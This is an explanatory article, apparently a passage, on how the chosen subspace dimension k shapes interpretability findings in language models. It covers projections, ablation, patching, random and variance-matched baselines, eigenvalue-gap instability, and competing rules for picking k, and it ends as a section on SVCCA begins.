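# How the choice of subspace dimension changes interpretability results, and how to report results across dimensions

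## What a subspace of dimension k is and how k enters a result

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Much of this work searches the very large space of those numbers for a few directions that encode one identifiable property, such as the language of a text or a tendency to refuse requests. These directions span a subspace. Its dimension, k, is the number of independent directions needed to span it, which many papers call the rank.

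The analyst has to choose the subspace dimension k, because the network does not determine it. This choice can enlarge a reported effect, eliminate it or reverse it. Most of the reasons for this are geometric and hold for any network and any concept.

### Activations, subspaces and projections

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The model's design fixes the number of entries in this vector, d, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) writes the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector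 before that layer, the output of the attention step (which brings in information from other positions), and the output of a feed-forward network. Every later layer takes the running vector as input, so an edit at one layer can affect all the computation that follows.

A subspace consists of all the vectors that one can build by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. Take k directions of unit length, at right angles to one another, and write them as the columns of a matrix V with d rows. The projection of an activation h onto the subspace is then Ph, where

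P = VVᵀ.

Multiplying h by Vᵀ gives k coordinates, one per direction, and multiplying those by V turns them back into a vector with d entries. The remainder, h − Ph, is perpendicular to the subspace, so squared lengths add up: ‖h‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖h − Ph‖². For example, if h = (3, 4, 12) and the subspace consists of the first two axes, the projection is (3, 4, 0). Its squared length is 25, about 15% of h's squared length of 169. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same subspace gives the same P, so the individual columns of V need not mean anything on their own.

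The usual way to find V is principal component analysis (PCA). The analyst collects many activations, subtracts their mean μ, and computes the covariance matrix C, a d × d table of how the entries vary together. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components. Activations vary most along the first component, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along the components, and the top k components explain a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance.

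A value of k means little without knowing which vectors went into the PCA. Lee and Vijayan pooled the residual-stream vectors of all tokens in 200 prompts, and 30 components explained between 40% and 90% of the variance, depending on the model and task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. They averaged the activations over all tokens with the same number of characters since the last line break, which gave 150 mean vectors. Six components explained 95% of the variance among those means. Averaging had already removed nearly all variation unrelated to the character count, so the 95% is a share of a much smaller variance than that of the individual activations.

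The method used to build a subspace can also cap k. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of building a subspace for the language of a maths problem. One starts from the mean activation of each of eleven languages. Eleven means differ from one another in at most ten independent directions, so k cannot exceed ten with that method, however many dimensions the model uses for language.

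### Measuring, removing and replacing

A study can use a subspace in three ways. The first is to measure how much of a vector or a set of activations lies inside it. For a single vector v, the captured share is ‖Vᵀv‖² / ‖v‖². Punglia and colleagues compute this share for the difference between a model's activations for the same problem in two languages. For a set of activations with covariance C, the captured share of variance is tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

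Ablation removes the projection and lets the network continue from what remains:

h′ = h − Ph.

Some studies subtract only a fraction α < 1 of Ph, which shrinks the content of the subspace but does not destroy it, since one could scale it back up. A more serious complication is that ablation sets a component of the activation to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is an arbitrary value, because the component may be far from zero on every ordinary input. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) therefore uses a version that removes variation along eight directions and keeps the mean, h′ = h − P(h − μ). The difference between the two versions tends to grow with k, because plain ablation deletes more of the mean with each added direction and so moves the activation further from what later layers normally receive.

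Patching takes the projection from a second input, B, and puts it in place of the projection from the first, A:

h′ = h_A − Ph_A + Ph_B.

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method. They took a prompt whose last line held 42 characters and swapped in the average activation for another character count. They did this once with the whole mean vector and once only within the six-dimensional subspace. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke the line.

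The formulas have fixed values at the two ends of the range of k:

| Use | Formula | At k = 0 | At k = d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | ‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖² | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation to zero | h − Ph | h, unchanged | the zero vector |
| Ablation to the mean | h − P(h − μ) | h, unchanged | μ |
| Patching | h_A − Ph_A + Ph_B | h_A, unchanged | h_B |

These endpoints are the same for every concept. At k = d, a badly chosen subspace captures everything, just as a well-chosen one does, so the evidence has to come from how early the result appears as k grows. The endpoint k = d is still useful for patching because it gives the effect of swapping the entire activation at that layer and position, which can be compared with the effect at small k.

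### What a random subspace would give

Whether a captured share of 3% is large depends on k and d. The natural comparison is a subspace of the same dimension with a uniformly random orientation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives the full derivation of the average share such a subspace captures. The average of the projection matrix P over all orientations must be the same in every direction, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. Every P has trace k and cI has trace cd, so c = k/d. A random k-dimensional subspace therefore captures, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector and of the variance of any set of activations.

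Measurements agree with this. In one middle layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, Punglia and colleagues found that a random subspace of dimension 100 captured 2.8% of the variation between translations, which matches 100/3,584. Their second construction, which applies PCA to the differences among translations of the same problem, captured 47.9% at k = 10 and 74.0% at k = 100. The first ten dimensions add an average of nearly 5 percentage points each, the next ninety about 0.3 each, and a random dimension about 0.03.

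The chance level for lengths differs from the one for squared lengths. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses a margin that behaves like a length, so its baseline is √(k/d) rather than k/d. At k = 2 and d = 4,096, √(k/d) is 2.2% and k/d is 0.05%, so confusing the two would put the baseline off by a factor of 45.

Chance also enters when a study compares two subspaces. If V and W hold perpendicular unit directions for the two, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles between them. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle that any vector in one subspace makes with any vector in the other. The next angle repeats the search at right angles to the pair already found, and there are k angles in all. The overlap is the average of their squared cosines, which runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. In symbols it equals tr(P_V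 P_W)/k. Averaging P_V over random orientations replaces it by (k/d)I, and because P_W has trace k, the expected overlap is k/d once more. (For unequal dimensions, averaging over the smaller number of angles, the expected overlap is the larger dimension divided by d, and a subspace that lies wholly inside the other scores 1.)

For two-dimensional subspaces in a model with d = 4,096, this comes to 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, drew random pairs of subspaces in three models and found overlaps between 0.0005 and 0.0008, as the formula predicts. Random low-dimensional subspaces in a space this large are almost perpendicular. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean angle of about 88.7 degrees between them.

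Because the chance level is so small, ratios to it become very large, and they depend on k by construction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted four-dimensional subspaces that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one in four subject areas, and found a mean overlap of 0.513 between areas. With d = 5,120, the chance level is 0.00078, so the overlap is 657 times chance. The same overlap between 40-dimensional subspaces would be only 66 times chance. Results therefore need to include the raw overlap alongside the multiple of chance.

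### When a few directions hold most of the variance

The k/d baseline treats all directions as equal, but in real networks some directions carry far more variance than others. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) gives an extreme case. It measures how concentrated the variance is with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which is 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and d when all directions share it equally. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the ratio is 1.4. Any subspace that includes the dominant direction of such a layer will capture most of the variance, a share hundreds of times larger than k/d, even if the subspace is unrelated to the concept under study.

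The same problem affects ablation. Ablating a random two-dimensional subspace at d = 4,096 removes on average about 1/2,000 of the activation's squared length, which would matter only in a very fragile network. Ablating a subspace fitted to data removes much more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the direction fitted to the labels held between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%. If ablating the fitted direction does damage and ablating a random one does not, the cause might be the concept, or just that ablating the fitted direction removed many times as much.

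A variance-matched control separates these explanations. The control is a subspace with the same dimension k and the same share of variance as the target, chosen without using the concept's labels. One can build it by drawing random subspaces that favor high-variance directions and keeping those whose share of variance is close to the target's. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) used a partial version of this control in neuroscience. It compared the ten main dimensions of neural activity while a monkey prepared to reach with the ten main dimensions during the reach, and found that the two sets were nearly perpendicular. With 127 recorded neurons in one animal, uniformly random ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only 0.08, so this result looks unremarkable against that baseline. The study instead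 drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings. These aligned more closely with each other than the real ones did, which made the separation a meaningful result.

Other designs match only part of this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen features to the control until the total removed has the same length as in the target ablation, so the amount matches but the number of features can differ. Punglia and colleagues matched the dimension but not the amount, comparing their language subspaces with PCA subspaces fitted without language labels. At the layers where capture was lowest, the label-free PCA captured more translation variation than the mean-based language subspace in two of four models (26.5% against 24.0% in one of them), although the language subspace had looked highly specific when compared with a random subspace.

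No variance-matched control of the same dimension exists when the target is the subspace spanned by the top k principal components of the full set of activations and λₖ > λₖ₊₁. That subspace holds more variance than any other k-dimensional subspace, so the analyst has to give the control more dimensions or ablate the target only partially. Subspaces built from class means or paired differences usually avoid this problem because they are not the top components of the full set of activations.

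Matching the variance also doesn't guarantee that two ablations are equally disruptive, because directions with high variance can have little influence on what the model does. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that steering GPT-2 (pushing its activation along chosen directions) moved the output by 0.12 with the eight highest-variance directions and by 0.56 with eight random ones.

Even the plain random control needs to be run again at every k, because a control that is harmless at k = 2 may do damage at a larger k. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed 256 directions, a third of the space, from the 768-entry activations of the small model Pythia-160M. On a bracket-matching task, the targeted removal produced a relative drop of 0.92 and the random removal produced a drop of 0.42.

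### Nested subspaces

Principal components come in a fixed order, so the top-k subspaces are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones. Going from k − 1 to k dimensions adds the eigenvalue λₖ to the captured variance. Since no eigenvalue is negative or larger than the one before, the curve of explained variance never falls, and its steps never get larger. PCA produces a curve of this shape on any data, so the shape is not evidence that the added dimensions belong to the concept.

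Effects on behaviour, however, can shrink as k grows. Suppose an output score equals the activation's coordinate on the first component minus its coordinate on the second, and both coordinates are 5, so the score starts at 0. Ablating only the first component changes the score to −5, but ablating both leaves it at 0. A study at k = 1 would report a large effect and a study at k = 2 would report none, although the second removed strictly more. Real networks are nonlinear, so such reversals can arise in other ways too.

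A subspace that explains most of the variance may not contain enough information for the network to work well. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* kept only the top 32 principal components of GPT-2's final layer, which explained about 99% of the variance, and perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The remaining 1% of the variance, spread over hundreds of directions, held much of what the model needed for its predictions.

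Sometimes the behavioural curve is simple. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) studies a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, and ablates a subspace that distinguishes four basic kinds of movement. Performance under ablation fell from 0.46 at the smallest dimension tested to 0.27 at the largest. Nearly all of the drop occurred by k = 4, as one would expect with four kinds of movement. Ablating random subspaces at each dimension revealed a smaller decline, from 0.61 to 0.57, which a control at only one dimension would have missed.

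Some methods train a new subspace for every k, for instance by searching for the directions that make patching work best. These subspaces need not be nested. The one for k = 5 may have little in common with the one for k = 4, so a difference between their results can reflect variation between the training runs as well as the effect of the extra dimension. A quick check is to compute the overlap between the two subspaces, which equals 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. If the overlap is well below 1, the curve of results against k connects results for substantially different subspaces.

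### Why some values of k give unstable subspaces

Analysts estimate C from a finite sample, so the principal components they obtain differ somewhat from those another sample would give. How much the subspace moves depends on k, through the gap between the last eigenvalue inside it and the first one outside. The standard result is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that needs only the gap in the true covariance matrix. For the top k components it reads

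‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2 · min(√k · ‖E‖ₒₚ, ‖E‖_F) / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Here E is the error in the estimated covariance matrix. ‖E‖ₒₚ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector, and ‖E‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles between the true and the estimated subspace. It is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and at most √k.

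A four-dimensional example has eigenvalues 10, 5, 4.9 and 1. If sampling error lowers the second by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, the estimated variances along the original four directions are 10, 4.9, 5 and 1.

| k | Explained variance | Gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ | Bound | What happens to the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 5 | 0.04 | unchanged |
| 2 | 71.8% | 0.1 | 2.83, above the maximum of 1.41 | one of two directions replaced, overlap 0.5 |
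| 3 | 95.2% | 3.9 | 0.07 | unchanged |

At k = 2, the third direction replaces the second, so half the subspace changes. The swap has no effect at k = 1, where the subspace contains neither direction, or at k = 3, where it contains both. Explained variance doesn't reveal the problem, because the wrong two-dimensional subspace holds 71.3% of the true variance and the right one holds 71.8%. But if the concept lies along the second direction, ablation at k = 2 removes all of it with one sample and none of it with the other.

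The theorem gives an upper bound, so a small gap allows instability but doesn't guarantee it. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a bound that remains efficient at smaller gaps when the error is uncorrelated with the matrix. Neighbouring eigenvalues lie close together in the long tail of a typical spectrum, so at large k some direction is almost always close to being swapped for one outside the subspace. Each swap lowers the overlap by only 1/k, so it matters less when k is large.

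An easy test for instability is to refit the subspace on resampled data and compute the overlaps. Sharma and colleagues did this at k = 2 and report mean overlaps of 0.69, 0.40 and 0.33 in three models. They call the subspaces stable because these overlaps are hundreds of times the chance level of about 0.0005. That standard is lenient, since perfect repetition scores 1 and two of the three models score below 0.5.

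### Too few dimensions or too many

If k is too small, the subspace misses part of the concept. Ablating the subspace leaves that part in place, the network keeps using it, and the analyst may conclude that the concept was unimportant. This could easily happen with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mean activations for successive counts trace a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues could predict the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect prediction. An analyst might well have stopped at k = 1, and removing that one direction would have left most of the curve's shape intact.

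If k is too large, the subspace also captures content unrelated to the concept. Ablation then causes damage unrelated to the concept, and patching carries over other properties of input B along with the intended one. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming in general that a PCA subspace contains only the features that produced it, since other features may share the same directions. To check for this, they split the effect of ablation by the next token. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break, which is hard to explain if the subspace contained much unrelated content.

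The two errors can produce similar numbers. A weak effect at small k may mean that the concept is absent or that the subspace is incomplete, and a strong effect at large k may reflect the concept or general damage to the model. Results from a single value of k are usually not enough to distinguish these explanations, and formal rules for choosing k only partly resolve the ambiguity.

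## Rules for choosing one k and why they disagree

Statisticians have proposed rules for choosing k since at least the 1960s, and interpretability studies have adopted several of them. Most compute a single k from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The rules disagree because each optimises a different quantity, such as reconstruction error, stability or predictive accuracy, none of which is the dimension of a concept.

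An invented spectrum of ten eigenvalues illustrates the disagreement: 38, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. They sum to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total variance.

### Rules that use only the eigenvalues

A variance threshold selects the smallest k whose components explain at least a stated share of the variance, usually 80, 90, 95 or 99%. The top k principal components reconstruct the activations with the smallest mean squared error of any k-dimensional subspace, so a 90% threshold finds the smallest subspace that leaves at most 10% of the variance unexplained. In the example, the cumulative shares are 38, 58, 70, 78, 84, 89, 93, 96, 98 and 100%. The 80% threshold therefore gives k = 5, the 90% threshold 7, the 95% threshold 8, and the 99% threshold 10. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one of these percentages. SVCCA, a method for comparing the layers of networks, uses 99%,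 while other studies use 90%.

The scree plot, which Raymond Cattell introduced in 1966, shows the eigenvalues in order. The analyst looks for an elbow, where a steep drop turns into a flat tail, and keeps the components before it. Software needs a precise definition of the elbow, and several exist. One cuts at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. The gaps here are 18, 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives k = 1. The Davis–Kahan bound is also tightest there in this spectrum, so the largest gap favours a reproducible subspace over a complete one. Another definition draws a straight line from the first eigenvalue to the last and picks the component furthest below it. The third and fourth components both lie 18 below the line, so this method gives a tie.

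Under Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule, the analyst rescales each variable to a variance of 1 and keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1. Each of these components carries more variance than a single rescaled variable. If the variables were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would equal 1. For a covariance matrix without rescaling, the corresponding cutoff is the average eigenvalue, which is 10 here, so k = 3.

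The participation ratio is 10,000 / 2,146, or about 4.7, so the variance is as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 4.7 components. The ratio does not minimise any error, and an analyst has to round it to a whole number, here 5, to use it as a subspace dimension.

All of these rules respond to variance that may have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the first eigenvalue doubles to 76 and the other nine stay the same. The participation ratio falls to 2.9, the Kaiser rule keeps 2 components instead of 3, the 80% threshold keeps 4 instead of 5, and the 90% threshold keeps 6 instead of 7. A concept on the third component would drop out of the Kaiser subspace because an unrelated direction had become stronger. This can easily happen in language models, where one direction may dominate a layer, as in the final layer of GPT-2 small.

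### Rules that compare the eigenvalues with noise

John Horn's parallel analysis (1965) corrects the Kaiser rule for sampling error. In a finite sample, even uncorrelated variables have unequal eigenvalues, and the largest ones exceed the average by chance. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size with uncorrelated variables and averages the largest eigenvalue across them, then the second largest, and so on. Starting with the largest eigenvalue, the analyst keeps components as long as each real eigenvalue exceeds the random average of the same rank. Later versions often use the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead of their average.

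The k that parallel analysis gives depends on the sample size. On the scale of the example, the third eigenvalue of random data averages about 13 with 50 samples and about 11 with 1,000. The third eigenvalue of the real data is 12, so parallel analysis gives k = 2 with the small sample and k = 3 with the large one. As the sample grows further, all the random eigenvalues approach 10, and parallel analysis eventually gives the same k as the Kaiser rule.

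Matan Gavish and David Donoho (2014) treat the data matrix as a low-rank signal plus independent noise of equal variance in every entry. They derive the cutoff on the singular values that gives the smallest mean squared error in the recovered signal when the matrix is large. For a square n × n matrix with noise of standard deviation σ, the cutoff is

(4/√3) · √n · σ ≈ 2.31 √n σ.

If σ is unknown, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value for a square matrix, and a smaller multiple for an elongated one. Ten variables are too few for the theory to be accurate, but as an illustration, the cutoff corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 17 with 50 samples, which again gives k = 2, and about 11 with 1,000 samples, which again gives k = 3.

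Noise has no obvious meaning in either rule when the data are activations, because a model that receives the same input twice computes the same activations, up to rounding. The variation an analyst might call noise comes mostly from other things the model represents, and it is neither independent across entries nor equally strong in all directions. Either rule can keep components that are irrelevant to the concept and drop components that carry it.

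### Cross-validation

Cross-validation scores each k on data held out from the fit. It needs a score that can get worse as k grows. Reconstruction error on held-out activations never rises with k, because the subspaces are nested, so the best k would always be d. Analysts therefore score predictions, for example by measuring how well an activation's k coordinates predict the concept's label.

The predictive score often rises quickly with k and then levels off, so the exact position of the maximum depends partly on chance. The one-standard-error rule therefore takes the smallest k whose score lies within one standard error of the best score.

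### A concept on the sixth component

Suppose a concept is one-dimensional and lies exactly along the sixth component, which accounts for 5% of the variance. The table lists the k each rule selects and whether the resulting subspace includes the concept.

| Rule | What it optimises or measures | Selected k | Includes component 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Stability of the subspace | 1 | No |
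| Parallel analysis | Components stronger than in random data | 2 or 3, by sample size | No |
| Gavish–Donoho | Error in recovering a signal from white noise | 2 or 3, by sample size | No |
| Kaiser | Components stronger than average | 3 | No |
| Participation ratio | Concentration of the variance | 4.7, rounded to 5 | No |
| 80% threshold | Size of subspace at a fixed reconstruction error | 5 | No |
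| 90% threshold | The same, with a smaller error | 7 | Yes |
| 95% threshold | The same, with a smaller error | 8 | Yes |
| 99% threshold | The same, with a smaller error | 10 | Yes |
| Cross-validation with the concept's labels | Prediction of the label | 6 | Yes |

Ablating the five components of the 80% subspace leaves the concept intact, while ablating the seven components of the 90% subspace removes it completely, along with another 88% of the variance. Two studies that used these thresholds could therefore contradict each other even if both applied their rules correctly.

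The largest-gap rule happens to return 1, the true dimension of this concept, but the subspace it selects is perpendicular to the concept. Cross-validation does better because its subspace includes the concept. The predictive score stays at zero up to k = 5, jumps at k = 6 and then stays level, so the one-standard-error rule selects 6. But the first five dimensions contribute nothing to the score. They are included only because PCA orders components by variance, and the useful component ranks sixth.

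The rules differ much more in a space of realistic size. Let d = 4,096 and let the variance along the i-th component be proportional to 1/i, a long-tailed spectrum. The largest gap still gives k = 1. The participation ratio is about 48, the Kaiser rule gives 460, and the variance thresholds give about 690 at 80%, 1,680 at 90% and 3,750 at 99%. If a study reports only that it chose k by a standard rule, readers therefore learn very little about the size of the subspace.

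### Selected values of k in recent studies

Supervised methods such as partial least squares and reduced-rank regression order directions by their relation to an outcome rather than by variance. In the example above, this would move the concept's direction to the front of the order. We might then expect the selected k to match the concept's dimension, at least with plenty of data.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, report an experiment in which the selected k exceeded the number of directions used to build the outcome. They used partial least squares, which finds the direction in the predictors that has the largest covariance with the outcome, removes what that direction explains, and repeats the search on what is left. They built the outcome from a single direction plus noise, with the direction accounting for 70% of the outcome's variance,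 and used 4,000 samples of 300 predictors. When the predictors were independent random numbers, the one-standard-error rule most often selected k = 2. When they were GloVe word embeddings, which represent each word by 300 correlated numbers, the rule most often selected 5 or 6, depending on how many predictors entered the direction.

The difference comes from the correlations among the predictors, as a small example from Lenartowicz and Plisiecki shows. Let the outcome equal the first of two predictors plus noise, where both predictors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Their covariances with the outcome are then 1 and 0.5. The first direction that partial least squares finds is proportional to these covariances, so it points along (1, 0.5) and captures about 89% of the signal. The method needs a second component to correct the direction, even though the outcome depends only on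 the first predictor. With 300 correlated predictors, the correction can take several more components. Independent predictors should need only one component in theory, and the selected value of 2 probably reflects the small correlations in any finite sample.

The additional components are justified if the goal is prediction. Going from one component to two raised the held-out R² on the embeddings by about 0.15 to 0.17, and every k below the selected one scored at least one standard error worse. However, selecting k = 6 does not show that there are six directions behind the outcome.

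In the same study, two reasonable criteria disagree on one dataset, where the outcome was the rated pleasantness of 13,365 English words. The held-out R² was 0.601 with two components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four. Rules that favour small models stop at two, but a significance test for each additional component rejects the hypothesis of no further signal at the third (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴) and at the fourth (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). A stricter version of the test, run once on a single split of the data, kept all five components it examined. With thousands of words, a test can detect a component that improves prediction only very slightly, so a rule based on significance will tend to select a larger k as the sample grows. These experiments used word embeddings, and it is not yet known how the tests behave on the activations of deep networks.

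Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, applied a threshold to activations from a language model. In-context learning is a model's ability to perform a task that it has to infer from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as a country and its capital, followed by a query. The prompts covered 34 relations with 90 queries each. They recorded the activations at the last token of the query in layer 30, and collected them as the rows of a matrix H. The matching rows of Y held the vectors that the model uses to score the correct answers as output. From n such pairs they computed

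C = HᵀY / n,

and kept the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values made up 98% of the total for C.

This 98% threshold applies to covariance with the answers, not to the variance of the activations. If activations vary strongly along a direction but the variation is unrelated to the answers, the direction adds nothing to C. A direction that predicts the answers very well still adds little if activations vary little along it, because covariance grows with both the size of the variation and the strength of the relation. Such a direction could be in the 2% that the rule leaves out.

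The selected k was quite stable. It fell from 69 to 61 as more examples were used to estimate it, and stayed at 61 or 62 between 150 and 210 examples. When the number of demonstrations in the prompt ranged from 2 to 12, k stayed between 68 and 74 without a clear trend. Tang and colleagues summarise this as a narrow band from 60 to 70, but say it does not establish an exact true rank, because k depends on the estimator and the 98% threshold.

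The stability results don't address that caveat, because both checks kept the threshold at 98%. They show that k changes little with the amount of data, but not how it would change at 95% or 99%. The estimator matters too. Tang and colleagues describe an alternative, which they call equivalent, that takes the directions from the weights of a linear probe (a simple model trained to predict Y from H). The two estimators agree when the activations vary equally in all directions, but they can differ otherwise because a least-squares probe divides out the variance of the activations.

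There is good evidence that the 73-dimensional subspace affects the model's accuracy. Scrambling the examples in the prompt reduced accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. Patching the 73 dimensions from the intact prompt into the scrambled one raised it to 60.5%, compared with 65.5% for patching the whole activation. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%. Those other dimensions were more useful in a separate experiment, in which Tang and colleagues took the change in activation that a prompt's examples produce and added parts of it to a run without examples. The part outside the 73 dimensions gave an accuracy of 39% when the change came from one example, but 58% when it came from twelve. The part inside gave about 66%, and the model with all twelve examples in its prompt reached 75%. The 98% subspace therefore holds most of the task information that the experiments could recover, but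 some lies outside it.

Other studies measure how many dimensions a set of activations occupies, without focusing on a particular concept. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, report that the outputs of attention layers occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, while the outputs of feed-forward layers and the residual stream occupy about 90%. In Llama-3.1-8B, 60% is roughly 2,460 of 4,096 dimensions. They collected 10 million vectors for each type of activation, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values σᵢ of the resulting matrix. They excluded rare vectors of extreme length because these can inflate the variance along a few directions.

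Their percentage is the effective rank divided by d. The definition first turns the singular values into shares and then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and d if all are equal. The shares use singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots flattens the spectrum, so the effective rank is higher than it would be with variances. For the ten invented eigenvalues, the definition that Wang and colleagues use gives 8.9. The activations would therefore fill 89% of their space, even though four of the ten components hold 78% of the variance. The same entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues gives 6.4, and the participation ratio was 4.7.

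Different definitions of dimension can give very different numbers. The final layer of GPT-2 small has a participation ratio of 1.4 out of 768 dimensions, while the residual streams that Wang and colleagues measured have an effective rank of about 90% of d. The models, layers and treatment of outliers also differ, so the gap is not due to the definitions alone. But a reader who saw only the two numbers might conclude that the studies had found opposite things about the residual stream.

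Two further criteria in the same study give different dimensions for attention outputs. The first counts the singular values that exceed 1% of the largest, a threshold close to the precision of the number format such models often use. By this count, attention outputs in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B occupy 74.7% of the dimensions, while feed-forward outputs and the residual stream occupy 100%. For the second, Wang and colleagues set each type of activation to zero and then restored its components in order of strength. Recovering more than 99% of the lost performance required 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The dimension of attention outputs is about 1,600, 2,460 or 3,060, depending on the criterion. By all three criteria, attention outputs have fewer dimensions than the other types, and this comparison is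 much better supported than any of the individual numbers.

### The case for a single k

There are still sensible reasons to settle on one k. The most practical is that it limits the number of experiments. After estimating their subspace, Tang and colleagues patched it, swapped it between relations, added noise to it and compared it across prompt formats. Repeating all of these experiments at ten values of k would have multiplied the work. Some applications also require a single k. Wang and colleagues used their result to train sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are each active only occasionally. They confined the initial features to the top singular directions, so they had to decide how many directions to include.

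Yet they also tested several values for this setting, with three random seeds for each, and showed how the share of features that never become active changed across those values. This is a reasonable compromise when later experiments need a fixed k. Testing several values also takes less computation than it may appear, at least with PCA, since one decomposition provides the subspaces for every k and only the interventions need repeating. An analyst can vary k in the main experiment and keep it fixed in the rest.

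Another reason is comparability across models or layers, but this is difficult to achieve. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a 90% variance threshold to 23 language models to study feed-forward units whose activity predicts sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view. The threshold gave k = 2 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 22 in Qwen3.5-27B, 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Fixing the rule therefore means comparing subspaces of different sizes, which have different chance levels for overlap and remove different amounts when ablated. To compute overlaps, the study had to cut the larger subspace down to the dimension of the smaller one. Fixing k instead would leave a different share of the variance outside the subspace in each model.

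A threshold also only makes sense together with the total it refers to. For repetition (a model getting stuck in a loop of repeated text) in Mistral-Nemo-Base, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports that the first three components explain 94% of the variance, but also that it takes 21 components to explain 90%. These figures cannot describe the same spectrum, so either they come from different sets of activations or one of them is wrong.

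A better reason to use a single k is that the analyst can fix it before seeing the results, which prevents them from trying many values and reporting the one with the most striking effect. If an analyst tested ten values of k, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. Results at neighbouring values of k are correlated, so the actual chance would usually be lower, but it would still exceed 5%.

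A k fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. An analyst who had committed to the 80% threshold before looking at the invented data would still have missed the concept on the sixth component. Committing to a rule is also weaker than committing to a number, because the data still determine which k the rule selects. An analyst can also guard against selective reporting without relying on a single k, by choosing a range of values and the main one beforehand, then reporting the results for all of them.

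Lenartowicz and Plisiecki fixed k = 3 for their analysis of word ratings. They say this sets the size of a model and does not establish the dimension of the signal. They say the same about selecting k with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. This distinction also applies to the other rules. A selected k is the smallest, most stable or most predictive dimension by the criterion used, and a claim that the concept itself has k dimensions needs separate evidence, such as a test of how the result changes at smaller and larger values of k.

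## Comparing the layers of two networks

Two networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually perform about equally well. Their individual neurons don't match up, however, so finding out whether they have learned the same thing requires comparing whole layers. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed a method for this, SVCCA, which begins with a 99% variance threshold. Researchers still use it on language models. Later measures dropped the threshold, but their results still depend on how many directions contribute.

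### How SVCCA works

SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. The analyst runs both networks on the same n inputs and records a layer from each as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, X for one network and Y for the other. The analyst then subtracts the column means from each matrix and does the calculation in three steps.

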